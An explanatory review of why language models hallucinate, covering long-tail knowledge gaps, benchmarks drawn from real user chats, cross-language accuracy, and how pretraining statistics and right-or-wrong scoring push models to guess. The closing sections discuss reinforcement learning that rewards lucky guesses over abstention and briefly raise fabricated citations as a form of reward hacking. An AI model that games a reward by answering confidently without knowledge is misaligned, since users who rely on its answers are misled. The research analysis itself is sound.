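# How language models fail in use: knowledge gaps exposed by real questions, and the spread of false answers

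## What happens between a user's question and a false statement in circulation?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots about subjects such as tax rules, drug doses and software errors, and the replies are fluent whether or not they are right. Researchers call a fluent falsehood a hallucination. Many hallucinations do no harm, because the user notices them or never acts on them. Others end up in letters, court filings and program code, where the next reader cannot tell that they were generated by a chatbot. Almost a billion people used general-purpose AI at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, so even a small share of false answers means a large number of them.

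### What a model's weights hold

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm uses a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, to adjust the model's weights so that it predicts text better. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the units of the network act on one another. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards come from human raters or, in mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result.

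A model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights alone, is a by-product of learning to predict text. Neither round of training stores facts one by one, as a database would. This knowledge stays fixed until somebody trains the model again, and it largely excludes events after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data more or less stop.

The record of earlier times is uneven too, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trace much of this to how models are trained. Each passage of text changes the weights slightly, and the expected change towards any one fact is proportional to how often that fact appears. A model therefore learns facts about a capital city well, but learns a village by-law that appears twice only weakly, and later text can overwrite it. The long tail is made up of the many subjects that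 each appear rarely, including languages with little written material online, regions with few websites, narrow specialisms, and history that nobody discusses on the web.

A knowledge gap is a subject or fact that a model did not learn, or learned too weakly to recall reliably. A model can have a gap even when the relevant text was in its training data. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that finds the relevant document in a model's own pretraining data and supplies it with the question, which improves the model's accuracy.

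The record is much patchier in some models than in others. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,094 questions from little-read web pages that contradict each other, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and put them to 32 models without any search tool. The three strongest models failed outright on fewer than 3% of the questions, while one very small model failed on 81%. Kimi-K3, the best performer, still gave both versions only 52% of the time. The test may overstate how much the strong models know, since Pan and colleagues kept only facts that also appeared in independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, and much local knowledge never appears in such sources.

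### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by its claimed source. Checking a statement against the facts can reveal the first kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

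To identify the second kind, we compare the model's answer with the document it was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text which states that the latest Summer Olympics, in 2024, took place on Mars. A user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to the text, and the model replies "Paris". That is true, but it is still a hallucination because the user asked for the location given in the text.

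Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. The meaning of the word shifted as models moved from set tasks, such as summarising an article, to open-ended conversation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Bang and colleagues compare an answer only with the model's training data and the user's input. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues add the condition that the model must state the error with confidence. They put abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, in a separate category. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

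The same paper offers a practical way to tell a missing fact from a misused one. The tester asks the question in about ten different wordings, without adding hints. If any wording produces the right answer, the model could access the fact but misapplied it. If every wording produces a confident error, the fact is probably absent or inaccessible, and rephrasing will not help. The result depends on the wordings chosen, so the test can overstate how much a model lacks.

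Three other kinds of failure look much the same to a reader.

- **Reasoning errors.** Here the model has the facts it needs and combines them wrongly. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the case of a model that works out 5+5×5 as 50 instead of 30. They file it under hallucination. It is better kept apart, because no missing fact caused it and no reference book would cure it.
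- **Outdated facts.** A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, since the answer agrees with the training data, whereas Alansari and Luqman list stale knowledge among the causes of hallucination. Anyone tracing false statements to their readers has to count the stale answer, but should record the cause separately: the model recalled correctly and the world moved on.
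- **Deliberate deception.** A liar means to mislead. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that hallucinations arise without any such intent, and cites a Google search summary from February 2025 that repeated an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The summary matched its source. The source was a joke.

### The model and the system around it

The bees came from a web page, which shows that a user interacts with more than a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the deployed system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Some of these additions can act as safeguards, which are any steps between the model and later use that can stop or mark a false statement.

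Retrieval is the most common example. The system fetches documents from the web or a private collection, and the model uses them in its answer. Many systems then attach citations, which help only if they are reliable. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. In a content-grounding failure, the source is real but does not support the claim. A company may also run an automatic fact-check on the answer or have an employee read it before it is sent.

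Researchers often test models with all of this switched off. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access to find out what each had absorbed about Colombian law. A lawyer in Bogotá who uses one of those models with a search tool may see fewer errors, or different ones.

### From question to reuse

Suppose someone compiling short biographies asks a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, which the model doesn't know. The model gives a date instead of abstaining, partly because models are usually tested in ways that give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". The search tool is off and nobody reviews the answer, so no safeguard stops it. The compiler pastes the date into the biography, and a second website copies the biography. These are examples of downstream use, which means whatever people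 do with an answer after the conversation, such as filing, publishing, coding or acting on it. The date now looks like any other date on the web, and the second website's editor has never seen the chat.

Surveys of hallucination concentrate on the early part of this sequence. Alansari and Luqman sort causes into six stages of development, from data collection to inference, when the finished model generates a reply. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use three stages (data, training and inference) and score ten earlier surveys on the same grid, which covers causes, detection, mitigation and prevention but not what the user does after getting a reply.

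There are exceptions. Alansari and Luqman include a short passage on harm in medicine, law and finance that calls for expert review, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses cognitive biases that amplify the risk. Shao goes further and gives equal weight to the "supply" of false answers and the "demand" side, meaning how people interpret, trust and pass them on, though much of the demand side is a list of questions for future research. The imbalance probably exists because researchers can run a model ten thousand times in an afternoon but cannot easily track what people do with its answers.

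### The arithmetic

Later steps affect the final number of false answers as much as early ones do. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers. Of these, 100,000 involve a knowledge gap, and half of those are wrong guesses, or 50,000 false answers. A safeguard that catches 80% of them lets 10,000 through. A second, independent safeguard that also catches 80% reduces that to 2,000.

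Written as a formula, the number of false answers that get through is

F = N × g × w × m₁ × m₂

where N is the number of answers, g the share that meet a gap, w the share of those that are wrong guesses, and m₁ and m₂ the shares of false answers that each safeguard misses. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves F. Better training can do that, and so can a more careful editor.

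The sum counts whole answers, so it uses a response-level error rate, the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. The claim-level error rate, the share of individual claims that are false, can be far lower. If 2% of claims are false and the errors fall at random, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim. Reuse also complicates the sum, because a single false answer may be copied into dozens of documents, whereas each safeguard can only reduce the total. To replace the invented shares with real ones, a developer would have to study production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released model, since test questions may expose knowledge gaps more or less often than ordinary questions do.

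The figure of 2,000 also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that an attack's chance of getting past every layer of a computer system's defences equals the product of the layers' miss rates only if the layers fail independently. The same holds for errors. If 5,000 of the 50,000 false answers rest on a mistaken web page that both safeguards consult, neither can catch those 5,000. To catch 80% of the 50,000, each safeguard must then catch 40,000 of the other 45,000, and so misses one in nine. If the safeguards fail independently on these, both miss one in 81, or about 556. Including the 5,000 that neither can catch, about 5,600 false answers remain.

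| Overlap between the errors that the two safeguards miss | False answers left, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| As much as chance would give | 2,000 |
| 5,000 shared blind spots, chance for the rest | about 5,600 |
| Complete | 10,000 |

Each safeguard scores 80% on its own in every row, so testing them separately cannot show which row applies. Safety engineers compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

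Different language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. This weakens the popular safeguard of having one model grade another's answers, because the grader passes any error it shares.

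A vote among models has the same problem. In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. That is a little too strong, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and it gave the weakest model the same weight as the best.

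Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where many models can choose the same plausible wrong option. When a model guesses a birthday, no wrong date stands out in this way, as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates suggest. Comparing several answers should therefore reveal a pure guess more easily than a misconception that the models share.

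## Which questions from real users fall outside what a model knows?

People now ask chatbots much of what they used to type into a search engine. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans. A language model sorted the messages by topic so that no human read them. Requests for information about people, current events, products or recipes grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Users were sending 18 billion messages a week by then, so roughly 4 billion of those were requests for information. The study did not measure whether the model knew the answers, and its sample excluded business accounts, minors, and anyone who had opted out of model training.

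Researchers need the text of real chats to see what people ask about. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million. Fewer than half of the transcripts, 478,498 out of 1,039,785, are in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that search-like requests dominate in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, but not in English, German or Japanese. One flaw in WildChat is that it attracted people who visit Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. A later, larger release also contains such strange spikes in traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024. Much of the usable public record of what people ask is therefore more than two years old.

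Test sets cover a narrower range of questions than real users ask, because their writers need questions with checkable answers. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that most questions in TriviaQA, a widely used quiz dataset, are about facts that appear between 100 and 100,000 times in a model's training data. Asking a model to write harder questions barely helps, because it can't write a factual question about something it has never learned. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) prompted GPT-5 for questions at various levels of obscurity, and about 82% fell into the two easiest of seven levels whatever the prompt specified. Badhe and colleagues add that common evaluation practices hide how well models do on rare facts.

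Adding another collection of web text to the training data doesn't much widen the range of facts a model knows either. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often the facts behind the TriviaQA questions appeared in five text collections assembled by different teams. The collections ranked the facts by frequency in similar orders, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

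### Six kinds of gap

**Rare people, places and products.** For about three years Li has asked new models the same question about what they know of USTC Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Users can't tell which gaps in a model's knowledge have closed in this way. Models have more trouble with little-known researchers. Given a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the person's field and one real paper, employer or co-author.

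**Events after the knowledge cutoff.** Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier the sample question "What was the inflation rate last year?" The question isn't obscure, but its correct answer changes every January while the model's weights stay the same.

**Local and private facts.** A user in a collection of real chats asked, "Where am I located?" Alpaca, a small early model, answered that the user was in the United States. No amount of training data could have supplied the user's location. Local facts are a milder case. WildChat users mentioned the Jeyam Driving School, for example, and someone might well ask whether it opens on Sundays. The answer may be on a single web page, or only on a paper notice on the school's door.

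Models can also lack specialist details. WildChat users brought up the Bruker Vertex 70V, a laboratory spectrometer. A model may have learned a great deal about spectrometers and still not know the answer to "What is the finest resolution of the Vertex 70V?" Its general knowledge makes things worse in one respect, because it helps the model produce a wrong figure of about the right size.

Some users ask questions that contain a false premise. One asked, "10 + 9 is 19 is incorrect, why?" Alpaca accepted the premise and answered that 10 + 9 is not 19 because it equals 19 in base 10. A model needs fairly solid knowledge to correct a user. If someone asks why a village school closed in 1962, but the school never closed, the model probably lacks the information to correct them.

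A model may get a question wrong in a thinly documented language even when plenty of English text contains the answer. For example, it may fail when a user asks in Urdu which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis.

### Two tests built from real conversations

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took 7,919 named entities from the English part of WildChat. About half (52%) had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models, the newest from 2024, each wrote a paragraph about every entity, producing 118,785 texts. An automatic checker split each text into single claims, about 27 per text for GPT-4o, and compared them with web pages the researchers had gathered through Google.

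The table shows the percentage of claims that those pages supported for five of the models. Declining to answer did not lower a model's score, so the last column matters as much as the others.

| Model | People | Finance | Geography | Computing | Entities answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 91 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 97 |
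| Llama-3-8B | 67 | 81 | 86 | 85 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B | 59 | 82 | 85 | 86 | 99 |

The models differ most when describing people, which makes sense because nobody can work out a stranger's employer or birthplace from general knowledge. Claude 3 Haiku leads largely because it declined to describe more than a quarter of the entities. When Zhao and colleagues compared the five best models on only the 5,891 entities that all five had described, GPT-4o did best, with 95% of its claims supported.

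Even so, only 40% of GPT-4o's answers on those entities were right in every claim. If its errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been about 26%. The errors evidently cluster, presumably in answers about subjects the model barely knows.

Wikipedia coverage made a clear difference. Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on entities with and without a page, and all eight gave fewer fully correct answers about those without one. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 dropped the most. Models without web search also did worse as the entities became rarer. (The measure of rarity was indirect: how unlikely Llama-3-8B found the entity's name.)

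These scores are too low in one respect and too high in two others. The checker was too harsh. When the researchers reviewed the claims it had rejected for 50 entities, 19% to 27% of the rejections turned out not to be model errors. But the researchers also dropped every entity for which they found no usable web page, which removed the most obscure subjects. And the test let a model give any facts about a driving school, so it could leave out details it was likely to get wrong, whereas a real user wants a specific detail, such as whether the school is open on Sundays.

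For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) looked for hard questions instead. They started with about 100,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats between users and ChatGPT, and narrowed them down as follows.

1. They searched ChatGPT's replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and "As an AI language model", which gave 4,270 presumably difficult questions.
2. They trained a small classifier on these and an equal number of other questions, then ran it over the whole collection. It picked out 8,067.
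3. GPT-4 sorted the questions into five types, and two experts checked the sorting.
4. They put the questions to Alpaca and kept only those that it got wrong, until each type had 100.

GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated on 19% of the resulting 500 questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 35%. The rates were 14% and 26% on questions outside the training data, such as requests for personal or real-time information, and 12% and 22% on confused questions and questions with false premises.

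These figures do not measure error rates in ordinary use. Alpaca's rate of 99% follows directly from step 4. Each type has 100 questions, regardless of how often people ask them, and one type is requests for offensive material, which has little to do with knowledge. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not represent everyday use.

Step 1 seems to me the bigger problem for studying knowledge gaps. It searched for questions on which ChatGPT apologised or hedged, so it missed those where ChatGPT confidently invented a biography. The classifier may have recovered some of these cases, but it was trained on the apologetic ones. The filter is therefore weakest at finding confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

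### How often a fact must appear

Kandpal and colleagues measured how a model's recall depends on its training data. For thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then compared the counts with the models' accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

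The counts overestimate how many documents give the fact. In a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten means perhaps three documents that give the fact.

Two tests by Kandpal and colleagues give good evidence that models do worse on rare facts because fewer training documents cover them, not because the questions are harder. In the first, people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. In the second, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model was already failing them.

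Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a BLOOM-style model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is about 600,000 times the size of the largest open model in Li's study.

### Have larger models closed the long tail?

Language models have stored nearly all the facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. If the model supplied the answer, they counted the fact as stored. They then tested recall by asking ordinary questions without the passage.

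GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, far more than Kandpal's trend line would suggest. Yet they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and still missed 11% to 12% when they reasoned first.

Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, even when it had stored them. It had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering cut that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

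The direction of the question also matters. A model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Changing only the wording made no significant difference overall. The rewording test that Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed for spotting missing facts may therefore miss some gaps, and anyone using it should probably reverse some of the questions too.

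Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to real use. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it usually answered all four versions of the question correctly, so it will fail less often on one straightforward question than the figures suggest. But every fact came from Wikipedia, which doesn't include half of the subjects in *WildHallucinations*.

Model size still matters a great deal for more obscure facts. Li tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Among open models of the same size, newer ones knew no more than older ones. Reasoning has improved at a given size because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train it, but a model can't deduce an obscure founding year and has to store it. Specifying one year out of the five centuries since 1500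 takes about 9 bits, and models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

The best models scored only 22% to 28% on Li's hardest level, partly because Li filled it with questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, had failed. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, though. Li also counts "I don't know" as a miss. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% overall, below the older Opus 4.5's 71%, and Li attributes the difference mainly to the newer model declining more often.

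Pan and colleagues found the same effect of size within one family of models. The very small model that failed on 81% of their questions has 2 billion parameters, while the family's 397-billion-parameter model failed on 8.5%. They also counted documents for each version of a disputed fact, and found that models were more likely to give both versions when the less common one appeared more often.

So the tail has shrunk, and two kinds of gap remain. A leading model has probably stored most of what is in Wikipedia but can't always recall it, and extra reasoning helps it do so. It may never have stored other facts, such as a driving school's opening hours, and reasoning can't supply those if they are missing.

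### The same question in another language

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) translated the same factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Accuracy dropped significantly in the languages with less training text. The model answered one question correctly in English and German but falsely in Urdu, so it had evidently learned the fact but could not produce it in Urdu.

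The cause is unsettled. Most researchers have blamed a barrier that keeps knowledge learned in one language from reaching another. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that they have overlooked a simpler possibility, that a model's answers vary more between attempts in the second language. If so, asking several times and comparing the answers should help.

Estimates of the gap between languages vary widely. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and found that hallucination rates differed between widely and thinly documented languages. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that 85% of answers were free of hallucination in English, compared with 24% in low-resource languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared English,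 German, Danish and Icelandic and found the highest rates in Icelandic, where up to 60% of a very small model's answers contained a hallucination.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such pattern. They tested 11 small open models in 30 languages and estimated the share of words and word fragments that were hallucinated. Each model's average rate across all the languages was between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, which has only 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate of any language, and Hebrew had the highest.

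Much of this conflict may come from differences in the questions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew theirs from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions covered subjects that Sindhi editors had chosen to write about. This is arguably closer to real use, but it may also have made the questions easier. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also measured errors per word, whereas Thoresen and Smart counted whole answers. The translated questions are the better test of whether a language itself causes errors.

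*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) warns that translation errors and scoring details distort comparisons between languages. On a task that models solved almost perfectly in English, GPT-5 lost 17.6% of its performance in French, sometimes a bigger loss than models showed in Swahili or Telugu. French training text is plentiful, so the loss more likely comes from a fault in the test than from a gap in the model.

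Readers may not notice the errors, because the writing can be fluent even when the facts are wrong. In *Left Behind* (2026), accuracy fell from 78.5% in English to 62.5% in Mongolian, while fluency in Mongolian was still 87.5%. Models differed widely. Aya Expanse, a model built to be multilingual, scored 82% in English and under 5% in Mongolian.

The strongest recent models have narrowed the gap between English and low-resource languages on some tasks. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a test covering Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.5% on scientific reasoning in English and 86.1% in low-resource languages. On questions about a supplied text the drop was larger, from 87.9 to 81.7, and open models did far worse. But these tasks measure reasoning and reading, and a model that reads Khmer well may still be unable to recall, in Khmer, a fact it learned in English.

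## Why does a model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A model that lacks a fact can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Claude 3 Haiku did so fairly often in the *WildHallucinations* test, but Mistral-7B hardly ever did.

One statistical explanation is that pretraining produces errors on rare facts even when the training text contains no mistakes. Another is that test scoring encourages guessing, because a model can earn a point by guessing but not by abstaining. Researchers who study models' internal workings have also found a signal that holds back answers about unfamiliar names but sometimes fails. These explanations concern different stages of a model's development and use, so all of them can apply to the same wrong answer.

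### Why pretraining leads to guesses

Pretraining rewards a model for producing text like its training text, and people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that such training leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof covers what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from anything else it has learned.

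Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next statement concerns somebody new as the share of statements that are a person's only mention, which here is 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions concern birthdays that the model never saw. It can only guess at those, and 364 guesses out of 365 are wrong, so it gets almost 20% of all the questions wrong.

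The model may well recall every birthday that appeared only once in its training data. The share of facts that appeared only once matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the data.

Kalai and colleagues prove the general result by using the model to classify statements as true or false. Half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts a date if it gives that date a probability above 1/364. For an unseen birthday, a model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies the true half of the statements. The proof shows that a model's error rate when it generates statements is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies them, so this model would get nearly 100% of unseen birthdays wrong.

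For arbitrary facts, this leads to the following lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the birthday example, s is 0.20, 2/E is 0.0055 and the third term is 0.0146, so the bound is 18% minus δ. The third term grows as N gets smaller. With a million statements the bound falls to 7.7% minus δ, and with 10,000 it drops below zero and is uninformative.

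δ compares two quantities: how often the model produces the answers that it rates above the threshold, and how often those answers occur in the text it imitates. Pretraining keeps the difference small, because if the two differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning.

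The theorem makes several assumptions, and dropping most of them raises the error rate. Real training text contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat. The theorem also allows only one way of writing each fact. It assumes that users' questions match the training text, but the error rate is higher if people ask about obscure subjects more often than the web mentions them, and lower if they ask less often. Real facts are also seldom as random as birthdays. A model can often guess someone's nationality from their surname, for example, so the bound overstates its errors.

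### Why the bound does not apply to a system that abstains

The theorem does not imply that a finished chatbot must make errors. A system that recites every birthday in its training text and answers "I don't know" to everything else never makes a false statement. The formula allows for this through δ, which is about 0.20 here because the system abstains on the 20% of questions about unseen people, where the training text would have given a date. This cancels the 0.20 at the start of the formula.

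A model that says "I don't know" when it lacks an answer no longer imitates its training text faithfully, because people seldom write that they don't know a birthday. Pretraining works against this behavior, but post-training can produce it. Kalai and colleagues mention an even simpler system that does this, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which returns "I don't know" for anything else.

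The bound also doesn't explain many familiar hallucinations, which come on top of the minimum it sets. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data. Its examples include references to books and articles, which chatbots are notorious for inventing. BLOOM's mistakes on quiz facts that appeared in several training documents are similar.

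### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say it does not know, although fine-tuning it on unfamiliar facts can eventually raise its hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess's average score equals its probability of being right, so even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

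"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions may lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice tests from tests with open questions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, such as MMLU, random guessing earns a quarter of a point per question on average. On open questions, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, guessing raises the score only if the model has some chance of producing the right answer.

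A low score on a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argue that evaluations motivate developers to build models that guess. The link is more direct when developers use a benchmark's scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. A common method compares the score of each attempt at a question with the average score of a group of attempts. Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, and a model's eight attempts produce one lucky right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average is 1/8 of a point. The lucky guess is 7/8 above the average, so training makes that answer more likely. The abstention and the wrong answers are all 1/8 below it, so training makes them less likely.

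Human preferences can also lead a model to answer instead of saying it does not know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train reward models on these ratings, so the reward models learn the same preference. Language models used as graders also tend to give higher scores to longer answers and often miss subtle factual errors.

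### The confidence threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a mistake. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns nothing. The expected score of an answer that has probability p of being right is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model's confidence in its answer is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1−p)t/(1−t). This is above zero when p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three for 75% (the 2025 paper mistakenly lists two), and nine for 90%. Some exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers, including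 India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Which model ranks higher can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. In the announcement of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores 24 − 75 = −51 per 100 questions, while GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4.

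| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | above 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | above 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | above 90% | −212 | −651 |

The older model scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.04 points. Anyone who minds a false answer even a twentieth as much as they value a right one should prefer the newer model.

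But if each mistake lost a point, both models would score below zero, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know." Even GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, and it would need 50% to break even. Nobody had told the models about a penalty, however, and they might have answered fewer questions if they had known.

### How much of the guessing do incentives explain?

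The comparison doesn't show that scoring caused o4-mini's guesses, because the two models differ in many other ways. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model has about equally little relevant information in both cases, but the honest response differs.

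Some evidence supports the incentive explanation. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), cited in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), warn that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. But developers sometimes resist this incentive and release models that score lower because they decline to answer more often. GPT-5-thinking-mini was two points less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4.8 likewise lost points on Li's test of obscure facts.

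Kalai and colleagues expect models to adjust once tests state the penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) repeats the case against accuracy-based tests. So far, telling models the rewards and penalties has had a fairly weak effect. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a method that states the rewards in the prompt without changing the model's weights. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reviews this and similar work, models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for mistakes. Telling a model to abstain when unsure also had more effect than changing the size of the penalty. Given an explicit "I don't know" instruction, the small model Llama-3-8B stopped answering most questions.

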